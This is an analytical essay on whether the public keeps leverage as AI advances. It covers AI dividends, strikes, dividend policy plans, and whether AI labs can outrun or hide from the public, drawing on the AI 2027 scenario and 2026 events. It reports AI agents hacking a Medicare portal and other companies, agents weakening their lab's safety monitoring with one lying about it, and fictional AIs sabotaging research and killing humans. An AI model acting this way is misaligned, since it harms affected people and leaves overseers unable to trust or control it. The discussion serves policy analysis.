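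Companies pay for the dividend through permit fees. Under the deal with China, countries cap computing power to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Companies trade permits under the cap and also need permits for robots. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* describes how the American government distributes most of the fees to the public. Because most other goods are rapidly getting cheaper, the government ties the dividend to computing power, so people's income rises as the country builds more chips.

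Accounts of the amount differ. Benzinga gives $45,000 per person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Astral Codex Ten gives $25,000 in 2033, the first year, and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation. The reported $1 million is therefore roughly right for 2035, but it isn't a precise forecast or simply a million of today's dollars.

By then few people earn wages. In 2033, 60 million AI agents work around the clock at 20 times human speed. They do as many hours of work as about 5 billion people working 40-hour weeks, roughly 30 times the present American workforce. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. About 60% of people aged 16 and over have one today, so around seven in eight workers would have left paid work.

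The United States also pays adults in other countries except China, which has its own AI boom. They receive an average of $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035, about a hundredth of what Americans get. They can't vote in American elections, so a president who wanted to stop their payments would have little to fear from them.

| Payment | When | Who decides | Who pays | Pressure or generosity? |
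|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: job training and unemployment insurance | August 2027 | White House | Not stated | Pressure |
| AI 2027, slowdown: COVID-style payments | Late 2027 | Congress | Not stated | Pressure |
| AI 2027, race: help for displaced workers | 2028 | Politicians advised by Agent-5 | Government, from rising tax revenue | Generosity |
| AI 2027, slowdown: basic income | Promised in 2028, paid by 2029 | Both parties, then the new government | Not stated | Competition for votes |
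| AI 2027, race: luxurious basic income | By late 2029 | Leaders in name, AIs in practice | Not stated, presumably the robot economy | No sign of pressure |
| AI 2040: Citizen's Dividend | 2032 or 2033 | Voters and the government | Companies that need permits | Voters' choice |
| AI 2040: payments abroad | Early 2030s | American government | Not stated | Generosity |

### What would the dividend cost?

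The United States has about 265 million adults. Paying each of them $45,000 would cost $11.9 trillion a year, more than twice the $5.2 trillion that the federal government collected in 2025. At $1 million each, the cost would be $265 trillion, about 50 times federal revenue and nearly nine times the roughly $30 trillion that the American economy produces in a year.

The dividend is possible only if the economy grows as fast as it does in AI 2040. Three doublings would bring today's economy to $240 trillion, which is still too small to fund the dividend. A fourth would bring it to $480 trillion, and the dividend would then take 55% of the country's output. AI 2040's timeline allows for about that much growth by 2035. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or between seven and eight doublings.

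The dividend would also have to take a rising share of the economy. From 2032 to 2035, Benzinga's figures rise 22-fold, while an economy that doubles once a year grows eightfold. Astral Codex Ten's figures rise 64-fold in two years, when the same economy would grow only fourfold, so the adjustment for falling prices must account for much of the increase. If the economy grew by, say, 10% a year, which is very fast by today's standards, the government could afford neither version.

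### Why a payment can't replace a strike

A nurse who is unhappy with the government can join a strike that forces hospitals to cancel operations. If a robot does the nurse's job and the nurse lives on a dividend, the nurse has no work to withhold. If the government then halves the dividend, the nurse has no way to reduce the government's income in response.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AGI to oil. A government that relies on taxes from its people's work has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to their complaints, but oil revenue lets a government neglect them. Drago and Laine expect AGI to weaken the same incentives elsewhere, because companies and governments will get their income from AI and no longer need most people's work.

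Income and payroll taxes supply 84% of US federal revenue, according to *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills 2025). If most people lost their jobs, the government would lose much of this money and have to replace it. In AI 2040, the government sells permits to companies, so its finances somewhat resemble an oil state's.

Oil states pay their citizens, sometimes generously. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, pay and benefits. In 2020, after oil prices fell, the government stopped a cost-of-living allowance and tripled the sales tax without having to face voters. Saudis had some leverage in 2011 because they could revolt, and the monarchy needed soldiers and police who were willing to stop them, whereas a government with robot police would not depend on people's willingness.

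Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and its parliament still controls how the money is spent. The comparison is therefore more worrying for countries with weak institutions. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes, so its example can't show what would happen in a country where hardly anyone did.

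In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) trace the same worry to the Industrial Revolution. Factories drew workers into cities, and employers wanted workers who could read. Living close together and being literate made it easier for workers to organise, and they could strike if elites refused them the vote. Democracy and the welfare state may have grown partly for this reason, and if so, they might not last once workers are no longer needed.

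Supporters of a basic income often argue the opposite. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a public appeal with more than 1,000 signatures, says that an unconditional income gives people bargaining power and the freedom to say no. This is true while employers still need workers. Someone who spends $4,000 a month and has $4,000 saved can strike for one month. With a dividend of $2,000 a month, they can strike for two. But when only 8% of people have jobs, almost nobody has an employer to bargain with. A dividend would therefore increase people's bargaining power most if it began before AI took most of the jobs, but the one in AI 2040 begins only when AI is already taking them.

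### Could people defend their payments with votes?

Governments already support many people whose work they don't need. Trammell and Ho point out that practically every developed country makes large transfers to people who are poor, disabled or old. They see no law of nature preventing this from continuing.

Benefits are also hard to cut once many people rely on them. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson found that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had cut much less than they wanted, because the people who stood to lose noticed at once and fought back, while the gains to everyone else were small and spread out. In 2005, President George W. Bush had just been re-elected and his party controlled both chambers of Congress, but his plan to move part of Social Security into private accounts never came to a vote.

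Benefits with an end date have a worse record. In 2021 Congress gave most families with children up to $300 a month per child. The monthly payments reached the families of about 60 million children but stopped after six months because Congress didn't renew them. AI 2027's COVID-style payments have the same weakness, since Congress would have to vote again to continue them.

Alaska's dividend is the closest real equivalent to the one in AI 2040. The state puts part of its oil income into a fund, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a share of the earnings each year. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of those earnings on government. But in 2016, with oil revenue low, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut each person's payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year because the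 constitution protects the fund but not the payment. Alaskans then elected a governor who promised the full amount, but the legislature still paid only about half in 2019.

Alaskans have kept their dividend for over 40 years, but they couldn't protect its size. A legal entitlement helps most when it is in a constitution, and even then someone has to enforce it. In AI 2040, an overwhelming majority of Americans would live on the dividend, so no party could easily win an election by promising to cut it. Votes would then be a good replacement for strikes, as long as elections are honest and the winners control the AIs. AI 2040's open research and competing AIs are meant to keep elections honest. In AI 2027's race ending, voting would not protect people because no human controls the AIs.

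### Would owning the machines be safer?

Another answer is to give people part of the economy itself. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital, meaning the companies, machines and other assets that produce income:

- With philanthropy, citizens have no control, and depend on the goodwill of the rich.
- With a basic income, they control capital only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate companies.
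- With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares on their behalf and can vote as a shareholder.
- With universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares and can vote them directly.
- With kill switches as well, each citizen can shut down some of the machines.

Shares have an advantage over taxes because shareholders keep their claim if a company moves abroad. Shares can also be harder to take away, since a government that cancels them is seizing property and will alarm other owners. But many people might sell their shares when they needed cash, so a government might have to restrict sales. People could also buy shares with a basic income, but Trammell and Ho suggest that some would save too little. They also suggest that widespread ownership protects even those who don't own much, because it keeps a few people from becoming too powerful.

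A single citizen's vote would hardly matter in a company with 265 million equal shareholders. Citizens would need some way to act together, as workers do through a union. A state fund solves this problem but gives their votes to whoever runs it.

Kill switches come closest to restoring the power to strike. If a tenth of citizens switched off their machines, production would fall much as it does when a tenth of workers walk out. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly, and they include it mainly to show how far control could go. It also depends on machines obeying the switch, which AI 2027 puts in doubt. Ownership can protect people from others who respect the law, but not from an AI that ignores it. In that scenario's race ending, displaced workers receive shares and early investors become trillionaires, but Consensus-1 kills them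 all.

### AI dividends in American politics

American politicians began proposing such payments while unemployment was still low. Brookings notes that the economic effects of AI were barely on the federal agenda until 2026. The plans differ in what people would receive and how much control they would get with it.

Alex Bores, a Democratic House candidate in New York, released an "AI dividend" plan in April 2026. According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, the payments would start only if AI displaced workers on a meaningful scale. The money would come from a tax on AI use, public stakes in leading AI companies and changes to tax breaks for automation. Some of it would go to worker training and to independent oversight of AI, which could give the public a little more control.

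James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, promised people "royalty checks", a share of AI companies' profits. The term presents the money as payment owed for work that the companies have already used. Knight (2026), in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*, reports that every citizen would own a piece of the companies, but it is unclear whether citizens would also get shareholders' votes.

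In 2025, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed an AI Horizon Fund, through which AI companies would pay for retraining, better unemployment aid and energy infrastructure (*Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership*). The fund would sit outside Congress's normal budget process, so legislators would find it harder to divert its money or cut its funding. It resembles AI 2027's job training more than AI 2040's dividend, since it mostly prepares people for other jobs and assumes those jobs will exist.

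Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest on ownership. His bill would put half of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million into a public fund, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion. A 5% return would bring in $350 billion a year, enough for the $1,000 he promises each of about 340 million Americans. But seven commissioners, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public's interest in the companies, so a very small group would gain a great deal of power while citizens received a modest cheque. The public stake would still be far larger than the 5% that OpenAI reportedly offered the Trump administration.

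In The American Prospect (2026), Congressman Greg Casar calls instead for an AI-funded mass employment programme. Workers would keep some leverage if the jobs involved work that people needed, such as nursing or building, but a strike would have no effect if the jobs only kept people busy.

| Plan | What people would get | Who would control it | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bores's AI dividend | Payments if AI displaces workers | Congress | Campaign plan, April 2026 |
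| Talarico's AI dividend | A share of AI companies' profits | Not stated | Campaign plan, September 2026 |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Retraining and unemployment aid | A fund outside the normal budget | Roadmap, 2025, with no clear path to becoming law |
| Sanders's wealth fund | $1,000 a year | Seven commissioners | Bill, June 2026 |
| Casar's employment programme | Jobs | Government | Article, May 2026 |

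A charity has already started making payments on a tiny scale. In March 2026, the Fund for Guaranteed Income launched an "AI Dividend" offering $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who had lost their jobs to AI (AI Coachella Valley, *First AI-Specific Cash Assistance Program Launches as UBI Debate Accelerates*, 2026). Its initial $300,000 covers 25 of them. The fund has also asked AI companies, including Anthropic, for donations, but recipients would have no way to make the companies give.

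Bores argues in Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* that people should demand a stake now because getting one will be much harder once companies have captured the value. The argument about strikes supports this, since workers have the most leverage while companies still need them. Mills would also pass a law in advance, with an index of job disruption that triggers a tax on corporate equity. But if payments start only after mass job losses, a later Congress could repeal the law before then without taking a cheque away from anyone. The law would lack the protection that has made Social Security so hard to cut.

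## Can AI development outrun and hide from the public?

Workers and voters have the most influence over AI companies while the companies still need them, so it matters how much warning people get. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect them to get very little. Their reasons are spread across AI 2027, its footnotes and the replies to critics, but five claims recur.

| Claim | Where it appears | What the public loses if it is true |
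|---|---|---|
| The decisive advances take about a year | The pace of the story in 2027 | Time to organise, and probably an election |
| They happen inside companies, before wide release | Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 | Knowledge of what there is to object to |
| Investors will pay on the strength of private demonstrations | A reply to a critic | Influence as customers |
| Rivalry with China outweighs unpopularity at home | August and November 2027 | Influence over the President |
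| The executive can act without Congress | The contract with OpenBrain | Influence through Congress |

The other claims depend largely on the first. Private money has to last only as long as the intelligence explosion does, secrets are easier to keep for one year than for five, and a slow Congress matters less if it has time to act.

### Does the decisive period last only a year?

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that full superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research without AI's help, and about a year with it. Steve Newman, whose criticism they answer, calls this a bet against Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a job limits how much you can gain by speeding up the rest. If AI can't speed up five of those hundred years of work, the job will take at least five years even if AI finishes everything else instantly, and Americans will elect a president at least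 once in that time.

The authors endorse a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argues that once AIs are better than the best human researchers at every part of the work, no task will require people, so the bottleneck would have to be something other than labour. He accepts that it could be computing power, which researchers need for experiments. But his guess, which nobody has been able to test, is that AIs with much better judgement about which experiments to run could get more than 100 times as much out of the same chips.

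Some AI company employees seem to think the explosion is near. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* interprets their July 2026 letter as implying that the leading companies are close to fully automating AI research. The letter is evidence about when the explosion would start, but it is little evidence about how long it would last. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi argues that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations about how fast progress will be. Disagreements about the public's role probably do too.

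Even if the forecast is right about the year, that year limits people's ability to react more than their ability to prepare. It begins when AIs take over most of the research, and AI products will have been on sale for several years by then. A law passed in 2026 would still bind a company in 2027.

### Does the money depend on the public?

Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer who once worked in German politics, challenged the second and third claims four days after AI 2027 came out. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, he argues that AI development regulates its own speed because the faster it goes, the more resistance it meets.

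Leicht argues that investors and governments are making increasingly large bets on predictions about AI, and expects that developers will soon ask for sums equal to a sizable part of a large country's GDP. To raise that much, developers will have to prove that AI works in the real world, which means selling it widely. Leicht doubts that small contributions to secret cyberwarfare programmes would be enough proof.

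Selling AI widely slows research in two ways. Customers use chips that researchers want, and their supply is mostly fixed years in advance. If an AI agent can work for twice as long and people use it twice as often, it needs four times as much computing power. The company also has to hire people for marketing, reliability and legal work, and may lose the culture that produced its breakthroughs. Leicht considers this the weakest of the effects.

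Wide use also exposes AI to a public backlash. People will see machines doing work they thought only humans could do, and a sudden change will anger them more than a gradual one. Leicht contrasts the mechanisation of weaving, which came quickly and led to violent uprisings, with that of farming, which was slow enough for people to move to the cities and find other jobs.

Leicht anticipated the reply that companies could keep their best models to themselves, and answered it in the same essay with the point about investment. Kokotajlo and colleagues then made that reply. They agreed that the effects he describes are real, but they think the intelligence explosion will take only a year and that private demonstrations will keep investors paying for that long. Their example is Safe Superintelligence, which was valued at $30 billion though it had never made a product. They added that development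 need not be completely secret, but companies will have more freedom to choose what to release.

The example is weaker than it looks because a valuation is what investors think a company is worth, which is usually much more than the cash they have invested. Even the full $30 billion valuation is less than a third of the $100 billion that OpenBrain has spent on its computing cluster by late 2025.

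AI 2027 requires less patience from investors than the reply suggests. OpenBrain withholds its best models from January 2027, but it keeps selling older ones and releases Agent-3-mini in July, so investors have to wait only about six months, with revenue still coming in. This makes the funding believable, but it also supports part of Leicht's case, because the July release exposes people to AI and they dislike it. The two sides mainly disagree about whether politicians would then act.

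Events since then have supported Leicht's view of where AI companies get their money. OpenAI built its revenue by selling AI to as many people as possible. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public by October 2026. A listed American company has to publish its accounts and its main risks, so it can't raise money through private demonstrations alone. Max Harms of MIRI had also predicted that companies would release models as capable as Agent-3 instead of keeping them for internal use.

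Leicht's other prediction has been less accurate. Companies have sold AI on an enormous scale without any obvious slowdown in research, and by late 2026 AI's speedup of research was ahead of AI 2027's schedule. Leicht says that readers who believe in a software-driven explosion may not find his model persuasive, so this disagreement also depends on the length of the decisive period.

### Would people notice a dangerous hacker?

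Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought AI 2027 underestimated how unhappy people would be about AIs that can hack computers on their own. In the scenario, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human hackers and thousands of copies can run at once, but this alarms officials and not voters.

Kokotajlo and colleagues stood by their forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027. (AI 2027 puts the figure at 20% in October, so the lower figure presumably describes the months before the leak.) They argued that AI's scariest abilities will stay secret, and that a problem can worry many people and still score low in Gallup's poll, as climate change did the month before, at 1%.

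The reason about secrecy got an early test on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old, and another was in a line of code that automated tools had checked five million times. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, and gave it to about 50 organisations so they could repair their software first.

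The decision resembles OpenBrain's. Both companies have a model with dangerous hacking skills, cite the danger as a reason to hold it back, and discuss it with the government. This supports the claim that the strongest models can exist for a while without being available to the public.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview but published the news about it, whereas OpenBrain withholds both. Anthropic released a 244-page model card, a document describing what a model can do and how it behaves in safety tests. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with extra safeguards.

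People can object to a model without using it, so public pressure depends more on news about a model than on access to it. The announcement of Mythos Preview is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the scariest abilities stay secret. However, Anthropic also had good commercial and practical reasons to announce it. The announcement advertised its technology, and Anthropic could hardly ask 50 organisations to fix thousands of flaws without telling them why. A company would have less to gain from publicity if its model was dangerous because it deceived its own makers.

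The point about Gallup's poll doesn't depend on secrecy, because people can know all about a dangerous hacker and still name inflation as the country's biggest problem.

### How late does bad news come out?

An incident in Australia shows how long it can take for the public to learn what an AI has done. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

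Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

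The news took more than three months to come out:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past runs.
- OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, after another 29 days. It emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed the message the following afternoon.
- The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.
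- The breach was public by 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

Australia's prime minister said OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026).

OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for up to eight weeks of that time, and the government took two of the remaining weeks to check and announce it, so for most of the delay nobody was hiding anything. In AI 2027, by contrast, OpenBrain knows what it has and keeps quiet, but the effect on the public is similar. If news of Agent-4 had taken as long to come out as news of the Medicare breach, the public would have heard about it around the time humans probably lost control.

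The delay therefore supports the claim that AI can outrun the public, provided the decisive period is as short as forecast. It gives less support to the claim that AI can hide, because once the breach was known, it led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

Companies later published a good deal about their own failures. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July and brought in the evaluator METR, whose detailed report came out in late August. Within weeks of the disclosure, 51 House Democrats had signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had hacked other companies, and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). By Fortune's count, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June.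 Anthropic published its own review in October.

Many of these cases involved other people's computers, so the victims might have discovered them anyway. Two cases that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October are more comparable to Agent-4, which sabotages research inside OpenBrain. OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, and one had falsely denied it. Outsiders were unlikely to find that out, but OpenAI volunteered it. OpenBrain's staff have to leak this kind of information, though about a far more dangerous system.

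Disclosures show that a leading company may admit to embarrassing failures months afterwards, which AI 2027 doesn't anticipate. But they can't reveal how much companies have kept back.

### Can insiders and outside testers speak?

A company may not stay willing to publish, so the public also depends on staff and outside evaluators for information. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was reminiscent of OpenBrain's removal of possible whistleblowers.

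OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager. Korbak said he was told, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang was told it was for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting and that she had asked them to remove it. Forlini (2026) reports both accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

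In a joint letter, the three fired safety researchers denied leaking to the press and warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

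Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the details. The effect on other employees may be the same either way, since someone who doesn't know what is allowed will probably be very cautious. This gives some support to the claim that companies can keep their work hidden. But the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and the letter was public a week later. OpenAI's former staff could argue with the company publicly, which people with security clearances on a secret programme could not easily do.

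Another insider, Coxon, reached a far larger audience. He was a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and when he left Anthropic in September, he posted a resignation letter that passed 100 million views within days. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the letter brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together on one bill. AI 2027's whistleblower also sets off a reaction in Congress, but has to leak a secret memo to do it, whereas Coxon could resign and say publicly what he thought.

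The government has been less open than the companies in one respect. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the top models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Voters can't judge whether the tests are any good without knowing what officials test for.

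Tying access to a release also leaves out models that a company uses only internally. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has agreed to share models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 internally, so the British government isn't told about it. The European Union is also behind, because OpenBrain hasn't released its best models there.

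California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, partly closes this gap. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The definition of an incident mostly requires death or injury, so the Medicare breach probably fell outside it. But it also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenBrain's evidence against Agent-4 might well qualify.

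The reports go to officials and are exempt from the state's public records law. With these reports, California officials might have known about Agent-4 in September 2027, but voters would still have needed the leak to find out. The whistleblower protection covers certain safety employees who warn their managers, the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger, but not someone who takes a memo to the New York Times.

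The European Union's AI Act also requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it mainly applies to models that companies have put on the European market. These laws make it harder to hide a dangerous model from every government, but they do much less to stop a company and a government from hiding one together.

### Does China outweigh an angry public?

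In AI 2027, the AI's hacking skills might have frightened voters, but officials see them as an advantage over China, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.

The White House continues AI development in August 2027 because it fears losing to China, and in November because it is winning. If officials treat both a small lead and a large one as reasons to race, no change in the lead will make them listen to the public.

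Leicht thinks this misjudges politicians. The Trump administration has promised to protect jobs, and Leicht considers it extremely likely to crack down on AI once people start losing their jobs. If it didn't, the Democratic candidate in 2028 or a state government could win support by promising to. Leicht also thinks rivalry with China could slow research. If AI made armies stronger, the Pentagon would want to use it throughout the military before China did the same, and this would take chips away from developing the next model.

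Real companies have argued, as officials do in AI 2027, that a frightening discovery is a reason to keep going. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it called the model's new hacking abilities another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

In September, by contrast, there was alarm in Congress after warnings from Anthropic insiders. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes one House Democrat as saying, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency". But the alarm has not yet forced a president to choose between appeasing an angry electorate and keeping the lead over China. The forecast's claim is plausible as an account of how officials think now. We don't know whether it would still hold after mass job losses, and the story's unemployment figures for 2027 are too low to test that.

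### Can the White House act alone?

In AI 2027, the contract behind the Oversight Committee keeps Congress out by using a real legal tool, the *other transaction agreement*, which is exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aren't confident that the government would use it. Even if it did, Congress would still control the Defense Department's budget.

The government acted at least as abruptly on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July. One analysis in Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although Congress had never passed a licensing law. The episode strongly supports the claim that the executive can act without Congress.

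It is less clear that the courts and Congress are too slow, deferential or uninformed to stop the executive. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, reports that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain security risk earlier in 2026 and that a federal court in California put the label on hold. The court acted quickly enough to matter and did not defer to the President, but it was protecting a company that had sued. A voter who dislikes a company's AI would struggle to show a court that it had harmed them personally, so the case adds little to the public's influence.

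Congress was also informed in 2026. The companies' disclosures and Coxon's letter gave legislators plenty to ask about long before anything as dangerous as Agent-4 existed. But legislators were still slow, and their letters, hearings and shared bill didn't bind any company, whereas the Commerce Department could act just by issuing an order.

The executive's speed could also help the public. If the White House can take a model off the market without waiting for Congress, it can do so in response to voters' anger as well as for its own reasons. People would have to persuade one elected official instead of majorities in two chambers. Acting without Congress shuts the public out only if the President doesn't need public support or cares more about the rivalry with China.

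## Does the way scenarios are written hide the public?

Kokotajlo and colleagues have reasons for expecting the public to matter little, but the way they wrote AI 2027 may also have made the public look less important. They followed a single likely path, tested their ideas in role-playing games about leaders, and set much of the story inside OpenBrain. They might have given ordinary people more to do if they had used a different method, even with the same beliefs about AI.

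### What the likeliest path leaves out

An Optimistic 2027 Timeline, Yitzi's reply to AI 2027, describes a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest that all help to delay AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that this could happen, and explained why their own story has no such shocks. Suppose each of the three shocks has a 30% chance. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome leaves out all three, yet at least one will probably happen.

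If the shocks are independent, meaning that none of them makes another more or less likely, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The smooth story, in which no shock occurs, therefore has about a 66% chance of being wrong. It is still more than twice as likely as any other single story. A story in which unrest is the only shock has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%, and one with all three shocks has a probability of about 3%.

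Real shocks are rarely independent. A crash puts people out of work, for example, which makes unrest more likely. Suppose the next few years are equally likely to be tense or calm, and each shock has a 50% chance if they are tense and a 10% chance if they are calm. Each shock still has a 30% chance overall, but the shocks now tend to occur together. The table compares this case with independence and with the two extremes.

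| How the shocks are linked | No shock | At least one | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always come together | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| They tend to come together | 43% | 57% | 6% |
| Independent | 34% | 66% | 3% |
| Two never happen together | 10% | 90% | 0% |

If shocks tend to come together, a smooth story is more likely than the 34% suggests. A story like Yitzi's, in which everything goes wrong at once, also becomes about twice as likely.

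Unrest could also break out at any point in a scenario. AI 2027 covers 33 months, or 11 quarters. If serious unrest had a 10% chance of breaking out in each quarter, regardless of what happened in the others, a writer who chose the most likely outcome for each quarter would leave it out every time. But the chance of it breaking out at least once would be 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. This is a bigger problem than the one in the authors' example, because the story omits an event that is more likely than not. Writers can avoid the mistake by checking the chance of an event over the whole period as well as at each step.

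The 66% is not the chance that the public matters, because only one of the three shocks directly involves the public, and unrest doesn't always change a decision. The other two shocks could still increase people's influence by giving them more time. A crash that delayed the events of AI 2027 by a year would move the leak about Agent-4 to the last weeks of the 2028 election campaign.

The AI Futures Project accepts much of this criticism. It says that perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario is anchoring on it, since even a best guess may not be very likely. It also warns that people rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, and a detailed story makes it easier to imagine. Its remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points. AI 2027 has one major branch point, the Oversight Committee's vote, and the public is equally angry on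 both sides of it. A branch in which the public was indifferent to the same leak would have shown what the project thinks that anger achieves.

Writing several scenarios doesn't necessarily restore the public's role, though. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built its five by combining six uncertain factors in different ways, and expects the real future to include elements of each. But it leaves out anything the British government might do, and the Centre for Future Generations dropped public backlash from its core factors. GO-Science commissioned a public engagement exercise for its earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* to find out how people saw the scenarios, but this didn't give the public a role in the scenarios themselves.

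### Who gets a seat in the games?

About 25 tabletop exercises helped shape AI 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, the exercises are useful because each player follows the incentives and goals of an assigned role. It says the resulting stories are therefore roughly in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is doing what best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing. This works only for roles that someone plays. If nobody plays a union leader, nobody looks for the union's best move, such as striking while employers still need its members.

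In AI 2027's 2028 election campaign, most voters want to stop AI but no candidate offers to, which looks like a result of this gap. By the project's own test, the story should either have a candidate make that offer or explain why nobody does.

Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes playing the game in 2025 with about a dozen people. The organisers gave each player a character with influence over AI development. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI. Others played the President, the President's chief of staff and, in a single role, the whole "AI safety ecosystem". Adler doesn't list every role, but none of those described is a voter, a union or Congress. In another run of the game, the general public mattered as users of AI rather than as voters or workers. They had access to the most advanced AIs for part of the time, which made little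 difference to the outcome.

An older game, Intelligence Rising, has more records. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players formed four teams, two for countries and two for technology companies. On each turn, a team chose two policy actions and divided up its AI research effort. The game tracked each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, but did not track public approval separately.

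Voters still affected these games through American presidential elections. Before an election, the American team sometimes used its actions only to help the President or the President's party win. When power passed from a Democrat to a Republican, other countries could no longer rely on earlier agreements, although how much this mattered depended on how the players portrayed the new president. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list elections among the things that disrupt long-term American strategy. No player in Intelligence Rising, however, is trying to get voters what they want.

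The public's reactions also depend on what the facilitator finds plausible, because the facilitator decides how most actions turn out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The three facilitators had helped design the game and were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Players tended to be young, educated and affluent, and 21 of the 43 games took place in Britain and seven in the United States. The designers would like to compare their results with games played by other groups. They list the game's neglect of small startups as a limitation, but not its lack of a team for voters or workers.

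Some games leave the public out for good reason. In an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, players advise the President during a cyberattack. About a week later in game time, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it. Voters could hardly organise that quickly, but AI 2027 runs for almost three years before humans lose control, which is long enough for a strike or a midterm election.

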